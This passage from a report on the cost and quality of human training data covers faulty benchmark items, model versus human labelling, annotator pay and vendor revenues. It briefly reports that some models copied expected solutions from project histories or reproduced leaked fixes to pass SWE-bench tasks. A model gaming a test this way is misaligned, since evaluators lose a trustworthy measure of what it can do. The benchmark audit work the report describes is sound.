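One founder said that it is hard to manage experts and control quality, but not very hard to find experts. Another said that the limit on the company's revenue was the difficulty of producing more tasks of the required quality. Good authors also need a rare combination of field knowledge and enough experience with current models to guess where those models will fail.

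### Errors that expert review missed

FrontierMath shows how many mistakes can survive in carefully written problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that the group corrected two of the hardest problems in January 2026, one for a faulty grader and the other for a faulty statement. In May, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had found what appeared to be fatal errors in about a third of all the problems. After people had checked these findings, Epoch AI released a corrected version in June. Of the 350 original problems (the total given in *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, 2026), 42 per cent had errors.

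| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |

The hardest problems, those in Tier 4, weren't more likely to contain an error, but Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 faulty ones there and only 5 of the 128 in the lower tiers. If it removed the problems it couldn't repair, the buyer is more likely to lose the whole problem when the error is in a very hard one.

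Software tasks have a different weakness, because their tests often come from real projects and were not written to grade models. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 such tasks, in which a model has to fix a reported fault in an open-source program. To choose them in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidates, which took about 5,100 reviews, or about ten for every task kept.

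OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found that about 82 of the tasks (59.4 per cent) still had serious flaws.

The most common kind of flaw is a test that requires details a correct solution doesn't need. One task is to make a diagram-drawing tool read type hints, which are labels that programmers attach to data. The tests require a function called "get_annotation", but that name isn't in the request, so a programmer who solves the problem with a differently named function fails. Other tests check for features that the request doesn't mention. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once, and the tests check all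 three, but the task describes only one.

The figure of 59.4 per cent overstates the error rate for the whole set because OpenAI sampled tasks that a model often failed. Tests that reject correct work make a model fail, so such a sample contains an unusually large share of them. The 82 flawed tasks are about 16 per cent of all 500. That is a minimum, because the audit did not examine the other 362. The tests for those tasks must accept some solutions, since o3 passed them reliably, but they may also accept incomplete ones.

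The same thing happens whenever someone selects tasks because models fail them, as Humanity's Last Exam did. Suppose specialists write 1,000 questions and 50 have a wrong official answer. A model that gets 80 per cent of the sound questions right will be marked wrong on 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so 21 per cent of the questions that look too hard for it are faulty. A better model that gets 95 per cent of the sound questions right will fail only about 48 of them, so the same 50 faulty questions make up more than half of those that look too hard. A developer that keeps buying tasks its best model can't solve should therefore expect to spend more and more on checking for each usable task.

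In February, OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew that advice in July 2026, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of the set's 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter checked them all and flagged 286. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4 per cent of the set. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1 per cent. The estimate avoids the earlier audit's bias, because the filter covered tasks that models passed as well as those they failed, but it leaves out any faults that the filter missed.

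*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports one person's audit of the entire set, which found that 15 to 24 per cent of tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's figures are higher partly because its audit also counted tests that are too lenient. Without the tasks where that was the main problem, they fall to about 23 per cent for the agents and 25 per cent for the engineers, which is closer to the post's range.

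The best score on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3 per cent, although only about 70 per cent of its tasks were sound, so models must have passed some of the broken ones. Lenient tests help to explain this, and models may also have had access to the expected solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

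In training, a test that is too strict wastes the computing spent on the task, which Mechanize put at $2,400 and which could exceed the task's price. A test that is too lenient can do more harm, because the model learns from work that should have failed. A blind solve will usually expose a test that is too strict, since a competent person fails it. To find one that is too lenient, someone has to submit bad work on purpose and see if it passes. OpenAI's agents were worse at spotting tests that were too lenient, naming this as the main problem in 4.1 per cent of the benchmark, compared with 9.4 per cent for the engineers.

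A single badly chosen tolerance can make a rubric too lenient. One ProfBench task is to calculate how much sodium hydroxide solution brings a mixture of two acids to pH 7. The criterion allows 0.11938 litres, plus or minus 0.001. A careless student might assume that the mixture reaches pH 7 when all the acid has been neutralised, and answer 0.12 litres. The pH at that point is about 9, but 0.12 is within the tolerance, so the answer earns the credit. Graders could agree perfectly on which answers meet this criterion without noticing the fault.

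### How quickly hard tasks lose value

Even a sound task is useful for only a limited time, since a pass-or-fail task helps only while the model's attempts differ in score. One measure of this variation is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. It is 0.02 at a success rate of 2 per cent, peaks at 0.25 at 50 per cent, and falls to 0.02 at 98 per cent. An extremely hard task may therefore have little value when the developer buys it, gain value as the model improves, and then lose it again.

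Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote the 50 original problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4 as short research projects. When Epoch AI introduced the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 private problems, or 13 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that by May 2026 a system for mathematical research had solved 23 of the 48, or 48 per cent. Three of those 23 had not been solved by any system tested before.

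The May score probably understates how much of the tier the system could already solve, because it predates the June corrections. A model can't normally score on a problem with a wrong official answer, and 19 of the original 50 problems had errors of some kind. If all 23 problems solved by May were free of errors, the system had solved between 74 and 79 per cent of the error-free private problems.

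Leaked answers could explain some of the rise. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, under what *Thinking Machines* describes as a verbal agreement not to train on them. The early results don't suggest that this access helped. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 problems that Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI (25 per cent) and three of the 28 that OpenAI could access (11 per cent), although these numbers are small.

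Leaks reduced the value of SWE-bench Verified. Its tasks come from public code that model developers commonly train on, and OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's researchers considered almost impossible from the description alone. In one of them, its reasoning included the missing detail, which came from the software's release notes. Private tasks are less exposed to leaks and so stay useful longer, which is one reason a developer might pay four or five times as much for exclusive use.

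Tier 4 is an imperfect guide to how long a training task stays useful. Its score is an average over different problems, so 48 per cent could mean that a model always solves about half of them and never solves the rest. Models have also improved unusually fast at mathematics, so tasks in other fields may stay useful for longer. But the best score on SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, also rose quickly, from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

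A shorter useful life makes each use of a task more expensive. A $1,500 task costs $300 per training run if the developer uses it in five runs, but $750 if the task becomes too easy for the model after two. Vendors also bear some of this risk. A vendor that sells a task without exclusive rights needs four or five buyers to earn as much as it would from one exclusive sale, and it has to find them before their models can do the task.

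## Comparisons of human labels with labels from models

Expert tasks are expensive and may soon become too easy, so developers have good reason to use models for whatever labelling models can do. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference comparison costs at least about $1, and sometimes more than $10, while a leading model can make one for less than a cent. He describes human preference data as noisy but not very biased, although people also showed consistent biases in the experiments on tone.

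### How a model takes the labeller's place

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had a model choose the less harmful of two answers, a job Anthropic had previously given to crowdworkers. The researchers wrote 16 principles for it to apply. The procedure went like this:

1. The model in training writes two answers to a prompt that invites a harmful reply.
2. A second model, the feedback model, reads the conversation, both answers and one principle drawn at random. One principle asks which answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.
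3. The software records the probability that the feedback model assigns to each answer, say 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. These probabilities are the label.
4. The reward model trains on the labels as it would on people's choices, and the rest of the training is unchanged.

A label that gives answer A a probability of 0.7 contains more information than a bare choice of A. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 0.7 label trains the reward model towards a score gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, while a bare choice keeps widening the gap. Bai and colleagues found that labels with probabilities worked much better than bare choices. When the feedback model reasoned in writing first, it nearly always gave one answer a probability close to 100 per cent, so they limited its probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent.

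The feedback model made 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. People still made the 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, wrote 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and made more than 18,000 further comparisons to test the results. In those tests, crowdworkers judged the new models less harmful than models trained on human harmlessness labels. But the researchers had also changed the test instructions to favour answers that explained an objection over evasive ones. Crowdworkers had favoured evasive answers in the older labels, so some of the improvement may come from the new instructions rather than the new labeller.

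Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google made a cleaner comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained one set of models on human preferences and another on preferences from PaLM 2, Google's language model at the time. People then judged the results but did not help train the second set.

| What people judged | Trained on human labels | Trained on model labels |
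|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful reply preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Reply rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues put the cost at 6 cents per model label and 67 cents per human label. At those prices, labelling the harmlessness comparisons in *Constitutional AI* would have cost about $11,000 with a model and $122,000 with people. Training on both kinds of label worked no better than training on human labels alone.

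The labelling model had to be large to agree well with people. The largest version of PaLM 2 matched people's choices on 78.0 per cent of the summary comparisons, and the smallest on 62.7 per cent. The smaller models also picked answers because of their position more often, so the researchers ran every comparison twice with the order reversed and averaged the results. They compared the 78 per cent with the 73 to 77 per cent agreement that Stiennon and colleagues had found among people. This comparison favours the model, because its test included only summaries on which the human labeller had been very confident. On helpfulness, where the researchers applied no such filter, the highest agreement was 69.1 per cent.

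### What recent comparisons measured

Most people can judge a short summary, so the early results don't show how models do on harder material. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) studied the subtler task of deciding whether comments on German parties' TikTok accounts were hostile to immigrants. They trained four small classifiers on labels from people or from models, and tested them on comments that several people had labelled. They scored the classifiers from 0 to 1, giving hostile and other comments equal weight.

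| Training labels | Cost | Scores of the four classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from people | $316 | 0.725 to 0.740 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.724 to 0.760 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.718 to 0.771 |

Three of the four classifiers did better when trained on the large set labelled by GPT-5.2 than on the human-labelled set. It cost $28 to label all 25,974 comments with GPT-5.2, including the test comments, which the researchers left out of training. A second model, Qwen3.5, did about as well as people.

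The $316 figure overstates the cost of the human training labels. Hakimi and colleagues spread their $416 bill evenly over 5,000 comments, but three or six people labelled each of the 1,200 comments used for testing and tuning. Spreading the bill over all 8,150 judgements gives about 5 cents each, or $194 for the 3,800 training labels. The other $222 paid for the testing and tuning labels. A buyer who used GPT-5.2 to label the training set would still need those to check the model's labels, so the whole project would cost about $250 instead of $416, a saving of 40 per cent. The percentage would grow with a larger training set.

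These were also quick judgements. The paid hours work out at about ten seconds per comment in the main round.

*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) compared an easier and a harder version of one task. Labellers read 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. In the easier version, they chose what each opinion was about, such as food or service, and whether it was positive. In the harder one, they also marked the exact words that named the subject. The researchers trained the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each set of labels and scored it out of 100 against labels that two experienced annotators had agreed on.

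| Source of training labels | Cost per sentence | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, three per sentence | £0.41 | 85.6 | 65.5 |
| Students, three per sentence | Course credit | 85.7 | 69.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small model | At most $0.0025 | 84.9 | 66.2 |
| One expert | No price given | 86.4 | 71.5 |

The expert's lead over Gemma grew from 1.5 points to 5.2. This fits the idea that expertise matters more on harder tasks, but the evidence is modest. The expert knew the dataset's conventions from working on the original, and the researchers report only one significant overall difference on the harder version, between crowdworkers and students. A stronger model might have narrowed the gap, but the researchers estimate that GPT-5.2 Pro would cost about $0.36 a sentence, which would remove most of the saving over crowdworkers.

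Gemma's repeated runs agreed with each other 90.2 per cent of the time on the harder version, while the two annotators who made the answer key agreed 72.2 per cent of the time. A buyer who judged labels by agreement would therefore have chosen Gemma's over the expert's.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models the same written guidelines that specialists in finance, law and biomedicine had followed. Four models without extended reasoning matched the specialists' labels on 64 to 69 per cent of 1,000 items. Accuracy varied widely even within one field, and in law it was at least 83.5 per cent on one dataset and at most 47 per cent on the other. Asking these models to reason step by step lowered the average accuracy of all four, and two reasoning models did only slightly better.

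When three models discussed their labels, they reached almost complete agreement within two rounds. Accuracy also rose, but the models sometimes rejected a correct label that one of them had proposed. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones would probably be more accurate.

Models need less expertise to label answers when they are given the correct one. In *When Models Lie, We Learn*, Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a reference passage and a correct answer, and had it mark the false parts of other models' answers. Marking about 70,000 answers cost roughly $535. By their rough estimate, a comparable human-labelled set with fewer than 6,000 answers cost $3,000. On 100 answers that three people also marked, GPT-4o's marks overlapped with the people's combined marks by 71.0 per cent, compared with an overlap of 76.8 per cent among the people themselves.

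All four recent studies are about classification. The labeller picks from a fixed list or marks words in a short text, and the correct label is whatever careful people agreed on. A labeller who compares two long financial analyses has no such list, and may need to find an error that nobody has described. None of the studies had a model write a new expert task, where the largest costs arise, or used the labels for reinforcement learning, which can amplify a small bias.

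### Sending only the doubtful items to people

The price gap widens as tasks get harder. Lee and colleagues' model labels were 11 times cheaper than human ones. On a harder task, a specialist might need an hour and a half at $110 an hour to judge an answer, so the label would cost $165. A model that used 100,000 tokens on the same job, at $15 per million, would cost $1.50, which is 110 times cheaper. The model's label will therefore almost always be cheaper, but it is usable only if it is accurate enough.

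A mixed scheme is meant to keep most of the saving by paying people to label only the items that models are likely to get wrong. One way to do this is to have several models label every item and send those they disagree on to specialists. For example, if a buyer has 1,000 pairs of answers to compare and three models agree on 800 of them, specialists label only the other 200. If the specialists are right 95 per cent of the time, they label about 190 of those correctly.

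| | Specialists judge everything | Models are right on 95% of the pairs they agree on | Models are right on 75% of the pairs they agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $165,000 | $37,500 | $37,500 |
| Wrong labels | 50 | 50 | 210 |

In the middle column, the scheme cuts the bill by 77 per cent with no loss of accuracy. In the last column, the models share a misconception, and there are four times as many wrong labels. The buyer can't detect this from the bill or the rate of agreement, because both are the same as in the middle column.

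The buyer can find out by paying specialists $16,500 to judge a random 100 of the agreed pairs. If everyone's errors are independent, the specialists will disagree with the models on about 10 pairs in the good case and about 28 in the bad one. In the good case, the total is $54,000, still a large saving. In the bad case, the buyer has to send the other 700 agreed pairs to specialists as well, which brings the total to $169,500, more than it would have paid without the models.

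Hakimi and colleagues found a case where models agreed with each other but not with people. On comments about border control, GPT-5.2 applied the hostile label 49 percentage points more often than people did, and Qwen3.5 did so 55 points more often. Changing the instructions and settings didn't remove the problem. Checking for disagreement between these models would have missed many of these comments. The topic was small enough to have little effect on the overall scores, so a buyer who looked only at those scores would not have noticed the problem.

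*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used disagreement between models to improve the labelling instructions instead of individual labels. Six models from different companies sorted 6,595 remarks by mathematics tutors into 29 kinds of teaching move, or none. Two education specialists then labelled 120 of the remarks on which the models disagreed and explained their choices. Another model used these explanations to rewrite the instructions, which raised the six models' combined accuracy on separate remarks from 53.4 to 64.9 per cent. Accuracy was 57.8 per cent with instructions that the same specialists had revised over six months.

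Each specialist spent about three hours on the new work, but had already spent an estimated 300 hours on the project, so someone new to the material might not do as well. The models did tend to disagree more on the difficult categories. For the ten categories on which they disagreed most, the score (out of 1) rose from 0.30 to 0.57 after the revision. But for the ten on which they disagreed least, it was still only 0.66 before and 0.73 after, so agreement was not a reliable sign that the models were right.

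Checking a model against people is therefore an ongoing cost, and it is high in some fields. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. To reduce the number of items that people have to label, its method draws 20 random samples and keeps the one in which the model's agreement with other models is closest to its agreement with them across the whole dataset. This cut the labelling needed by 32.5 per cent compared with an ordinary random sample, and saved up to $1,041.67 on one medical dataset. But because the method uses other models in place of people to choose the sample, it may work worse where all the models share a blind spot.

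### From judging answers to writing criteria

Writing a criterion is often a better use of an hour of expensive human time than judging a single answer, because a model can apply the criterion to every answer. A criterion is also easier to correct. A developer that changes its mind about what a good answer is can rewrite a principle and run the feedback model again, instead of collecting new human comparisons. When some of their models became preachy and added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to their replies, Bai and colleagues rewrote the principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

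Sixteen general principles may be enough for a model to identify a harmful reply, but not to check whether a tax calculation is right. A model can check the calculation using a rubric written for that problem, because the rubric gives it the answer, much as GPT-4o had the answer in Rykov and colleagues' work.

Splitting a judgement into parts can help even without an answer key. Hakimi and colleagues first asked people a single question about hostility, and their answers agreed only slightly better than chance. They then asked whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and separately whether it portrayed the group negatively. The change also helped GPT-5.2, which had labelled 62 per cent of comments about welfare and economic competition as hostile. With two questions, it labelled 34 per cent as hostile, almost exactly the human rate. The two questions did not fix its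 labels for comments about border control, so clearer criteria don't remove every bias.

Experts who write criteria still need to judge some answers. He and colleagues also had their specialists edit instructions that a model had drafted. Each specialist spent under an hour on this, and accuracy rose to 53.7 per cent at best, hardly above where it started. Answering the model's questions about how to apply the categories took three hours and raised accuracy to as much as 60.5 per cent. Labelling difficult cases and giving reasons took slightly less time and worked best. The ranking is tentative because the three methods covered different categories and only two people took part. It suggests that experts should judge a few hard cases and leave most of the drafting to a model.

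### Labellers who use models without saying so

Labellers paid for their own judgement can instead get an answer from a chatbot in seconds. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) gave workers on Mechanical Turk a summarising task and checked their keystrokes and text for signs of model use. They estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of the workers had used a model. A later study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated the share at around 30 per cent when workers had no instructions about model use. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to use one, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this share by about half.

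These estimates are three years old and concern a task that chatbots do well, so they are weak evidence of whether a physician writing a rubric in 2026 would use one. Better models have made using them more tempting, but some vendors now monitor labellers' computers. Donhauser and colleagues prohibited outside help in their 2026 study but could not rule out that some students and crowdworkers had used a model.

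A buyer loses money when labels sold as human come from a chatbot. If it orders 10,000 comparisons at $10 each and 30 per cent come from a chatbot, it has spent $30,000 on labels it could have made itself for less than $30.

"Human" labels that secretly come from a model do more damage when the buyer uses them to check a model. Suppose a model agrees with people 75 per cent of the time, but three in ten of the "human" labels come from that same model. The measured agreement will be 82.5 per cent, and the buyer may decide that it needs fewer human labellers. In a mixed scheme, specialists receive the items that are hardest for models, so a specialist who passes them to a chatbot returns them to the kind of labeller that had already failed.

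Labellers' undeclared use of models is hard to discourage because the work often looks good. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* found that summaries written with a model were of high quality but resembled one another. Training on such uniform text may make later models worse. In the same study, workers asked not to use a model included fewer of the keywords that carried essential information. A vendor that pays according to reviewers' scores may therefore reward labellers who use a chatbot and don't mention it.

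## Wages, vendor revenues and laboratory budgets

Earlier calculations mostly assumed that a specialist earns $110 an hour. This is close to the average reported in autumn 2026 for Mercor, the vendor that hired Katya. Public figures on pay come mainly from job advertisements and from vendors' websites and executives, who want to attract workers and clients. These figures show the hourly rate a company offers, but not how many hours a labeller can get.

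### Advertised pay in 2026

In October, Bloomberg reported that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour to help train AI models. According to PYMNTS's summary of the report, specialists in condensed matter physics could get $170 and software engineers up to $120. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) gives the same rates without naming Bloomberg, and cautions that listings don't show how common such work is.

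Most lawyers would get much less than $400. Mercor advertised rates of $60 to $150 an hour for lawyers, according to the Swedish article *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* in Dagens PS. An Italian lawyer said his assignments started at about $80.

Other rates come from Mercor's January listings, as reported by Fortune (2026) and Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, and from Ben's Bites' summary of a Financial Times profile of the company.

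| Work | Hourly rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Bilingual experts | From $10 | Fortune |
| Simple tasks | $12 to $25 | Mercor's survey of job sites, in Dagens PS |
| Video editors | Up to $45 | Mint |
| Software engineers | $70 to $110 | A listing by Mercor |
| Lawyers | $60 to $150 | Dagens PS |
| Poets | Up to $150 | Mint |
| Finance experts | $60 to $180 | Dagens PS |
| Doctors | $110 to $250 | Dagens PS |
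| Radiologists | Up to $375 | Financial Times, in Ben's Bites |
| Civil rights attorneys | Up to $400 | Bloomberg, in PYMNTS |

Some reported pay rates are higher. The headline in Advisor Perspectives mentions $1,000 an hour, and a recruiting blog post, *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2026), gives more than $500 for some experts. Maximum rates are a poor guide to a labelling budget unless we know how many people receive them.

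Published figures for Mercor's average rate range from $86 to about $125. Fortune found $86 on the company's website in January 2026, and the Financial Times profile gave $95. Dagens PS reports $111 from Mercor's page for experts and about $125 from a Fast Company interview with Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody. EconoTimes gives $110 for October. The front page of Mercor's website has also shown $91, labelled the "average contracted rate".

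Several of these could be correct at once. Suppose one labeller works one hour at $200 an hour and another works ten hours at $50 an hour. Their average contracted rate is $125, but the average pay per hour worked, which is what a buyer's costs depend on, is about $64.

AI trainers across the industry earn an average of $31 an hour, according to salary data that Mercor compiled from Glassdoor, ZipRecruiter and Indeed. Mercor says its own average is $111, about 3.6 times as high, so its pay is a poor guide to what labellers are offered elsewhere.

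A high hourly rate can also come with very little work. According to the Financial Times profile, Mercor paid about $2 million a day to about 30,000 experts. At $95 an hour, that covers roughly 21,000 hours of work a day, or an average of 42 minutes per expert. Presumably some worked full days and many others had no project.

### Higher rates or different people

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) cites reporting by Dzieza that annotation for all kinds of machine learning paid about $1 to $50 an hour in 2023. The top advertised rate for attorneys is now eight times the upper end of that range, but rates for simple tasks still fall within it.

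Labellers' average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise if specialists do more of the work. Suppose generalists earn $20 an hour and specialists $110, in both 2023 and 2026. If specialists work 10 per cent of the hours in 2023 and 60 per cent in 2026, average pay rises from $29 to $74 an hour.

The studies described earlier allow a rough comparison of rates for the same kind of work, done by generalists, at different times. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers on Prolific had median earnings of over £13 an hour in 2023, and Hartmann's crowdworkers on the same site got £15 in 2026. That is a rise of no more than about 15 per cent in three years, and researchers set the pay in both cases.

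Pay for specialists may instead have fallen, but two advertisements can't establish a trend when rates differ so much between projects. An older Mercor listing, *Medical Expert*, offered $130 to $180 an hour, and a newer one with the same title offered $110 to $125, about a quarter less at the midpoint. The two projects may have needed different kinds of doctor. In finance, one Mercor listing offered a "Finance Expert" $70 to $80 an hour, while another, *Economics and Finance Experts*, offered $100 to $130.

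There is better evidence that vendors are hiring different kinds of workers. Mint reports that Mercor hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, and by the following autumn Foody claimed that its network included over 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and researchers. Experts now make up 30 per cent of participants on Prolific, according to PYMNTS.

Educated labellers are not new, so the change is mostly towards particular professions. In 2022, 17 of the 19 InstructGPT labellers who answered OpenAI's survey had at least a bachelor's degree. In a survey of US annotators by Oxford Economics (2025), which Scale AI hosts on its website, 84 per cent did, double the share in the US workforce. People with a degree in any subject could usefully compare chat replies, but a rubric for reading X-rays requires a radiologist, who already has well-paid work. One physician told Fast Company that Mercor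 paid him about the same per hour as his medical job.

So changes in the mix of workers probably explain more of the rise in average pay than higher rates for the same skill do, though there are few comparisons to go on. Foody also told Fast Company that developers want three to four times as many experts as Mercor can supply. A shortage that large should push rates up quickly, but the medical listings show no sign of this. He may be referring only to vetted experts who can start at once, and he runs a company that sells access to them. His claim also conflicts with one founder's remark to Barber and Denain that experts aren't very hard to find.

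### What vendors bill

Vendors' revenue gives a rough idea of what developers spend on labelling. Some figures are companies' own claims and others come from journalists or investment researchers, so the table gives the origin of each. Zhu and Kang quote Bloomberg on Scale AI in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. The most recent Mercor figure comes from a post by Foody that appears in NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. Estimates for the smaller vendors come from Sacra's *$350M/year Mercor for human personality*.

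| Vendor | Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | About $870 million | Revenue in 2024 | Bloomberg, in Zhu and Kang |
| Scale AI | $2 billion | Sales it expected for 2025 | Bloomberg, in Zhu and Kang |
| Surge AI | Over $1 billion | Revenue | Fast Company, in Dagens PS |
| Mercor | $614 million | Gross revenue, first half of 2026 | Documents seen by The Information |
| Mercor | $250 million | Gross revenue in one month, autumn 2026 | Foody, in NDTV |
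| Prolific | $350 million a year | Revenue estimate | Sacra |
| micro1 | $300 million a year | Annualised revenue, April 2026 | Sacra |
| Invisible | $134 million | Revenue in 2024 | Sacra |

Scale AI's forecast predates Meta's purchase of 49 per cent of the company in June 2025, a stake worth about $14 billion at a valuation of around $29 billion. Meta competes with the other developers that buy labels, so they had a reason to move their work elsewhere. Surge AI, whose customers include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, passed $1 billion in revenue without raising venture capital.

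Mercor began as a recruitment company. According to Contrary Research, Mercor built an AI interviewer in 2023 to screen job candidates, and expanded into training data between 2024 and 2025, when developers needed specialists and Mercor already had a pool of them.

Journalists often give Mercor's revenue as a run rate, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The run rate passed $2 billion in June 2026, so Mercor billed about $167 million that month. Its actual revenue for the first half of the year was $614 million, an average of about $102 million a month. By November, Foody was claiming $250 million a month, a run rate of $3 billion.

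The comparison attached to Mercor's $614 million changed when another outlet repeated it. The Information reported that the figure was 70 per cent more than revenue in all of 2025, which puts 2025 revenue at about $361 million. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) gives the 70 per cent as growth over the same period a year earlier, which would mean Mercor billed about $361 million in the first half of 2025. Since the same article says that $614 million exceeds revenue for the whole of 2025, less than $253 million would remain for the second half. Revenue would then have fallen during a very fast expansion, so The Information's wording is much more plausible.

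About 91 per cent of Mercor's first-half revenue, or $559 million, came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build products on. Losing one of these customers could be costly. Meta paused its work with Mercor after a security incident in March and had not resumed by July, according to a Wired report cited by 茄子.

Mercor told potential investors that it expects less than a third of its revenue to come from such companies by 2030. It now has more than 100 customers, according to Foody. Mercor also plans to open an office in Asia and wants Chinese model developers as clients, according to two unnamed people cited in The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

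The latest annual figures for the six vendors in the table add up to about $6.8 billion, using Scale AI's forecast and taking Surge AI at exactly $1 billion. This total is very rough because it mixes years, includes work for customers who don't train language models, and leaves out other vendors and the labelling that developers organise themselves.

### What Mercor keeps

Most of Mercor's gross revenue goes to labellers. If they receive 60 to 70 per cent, the company keeps $184 million to $246 million of the $614 million. 茄子, citing The Information, puts their share at about two thirds and Mercor's gross margin at 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 27 per cent in 2025. These two shares add up to about 100 per cent, so labellers' pay seems to be nearly all of Mercor's direct cost.

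Mercor's published payout figures fit this fairly well. Two thirds of June's $167 million would have been about $3.7 million a day, and the front page of Mercor's website lists daily payouts of more than $4 million. At the same share, the later figure of $250 million a month would require about $5.5 million a day, so the website may be out of date, or labellers may be getting a smaller share.

If labellers' pay is the only direct cost, the margin determines how much a client pays for an hour of work:

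client's hourly cost = labeller's hourly wage / (1 − gross margin)

| Period | Gross margin | Client's cost for a $110 hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 27% | $151 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 33% | $164 |
| 2027, Mercor's forecast | 46% | $204 |
| 2030, Mercor's forecast | 56% | $250 |

The earlier illustration left out the vendor's margin. At a margin of 33 per cent, the expert task that cost $1,650 in wages would cost a client about $2,460. That task needed 15 paid hours, including review and rejected work. At the same wage and margin, $2,000, the top of the usual price range for a training task, would pay for only about 12 hours. The typical task therefore probably takes fewer paid hours than this one, or its labellers earn less than $110 an hour.

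Mercor pays more than 400 employees and its other running costs out of its gross margin, so its profit is lower than that margin. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) writes that the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries.

The forecast margins do not require lower wages, because a vendor can sell the same dataset or copy of a business application to several clients without new hours of labelling. Mercor's purchase of Deeptune, whose team had recreated hundreds of such applications, fits this strategy. But the forecasts come from a company that was raising money, and they depend on clients accepting the higher prices.

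Developers can also do the work in-house instead of using a vendor. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers had recently begun to do substantially more of it themselves. This avoids the vendor's margin, which is $54 an hour in the second-quarter example, and keeps training plans confidential. However, a vendor can staff a large project faster than a developer could hire people.

### What laboratories budget

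The public learns about developers' budgets mostly from second-hand reports. Lu cites a 2025 TIME investigation, which found that each major AI developer was spending about $1 billion a year on human-made training data. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year.

These similar amounts cover different things. The TIME estimate is for human-made data in general. Anthropic's figure is for environments, which require a lot of software engineering as well as expert-written tasks, and it excludes ordinary preference comparisons. That figure was also only under discussion, so Anthropic may have spent more or less.

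The TIME estimate is at least plausible given the vendors' revenue. Five developers spending $1 billion each would spend $5 billion in total, while six vendors' combined revenue is roughly $6.8 billion, including revenue from other customers.

Individual environment contracts are much smaller than these budgets. One founder told Barber and Denain that contracts were often worth seven figures or more per quarter, and a researcher at a newer AI company had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000. At $1 million a quarter, or $4 million a year, a $1 billion budget would pay for 250 contracts for a year. A developer spending that much would probably sign some far larger contracts or build many environments itself.

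By Barber and Denain's figures, OpenAI's research and development compute would cost about $19 billion in 2026, roughly double the 2025 amount. If OpenAI spent the $1 billion on human data that TIME attributes to each major developer, that was about 11 per cent of what it spent on research compute in 2025.

### Does human data cost more than compute?

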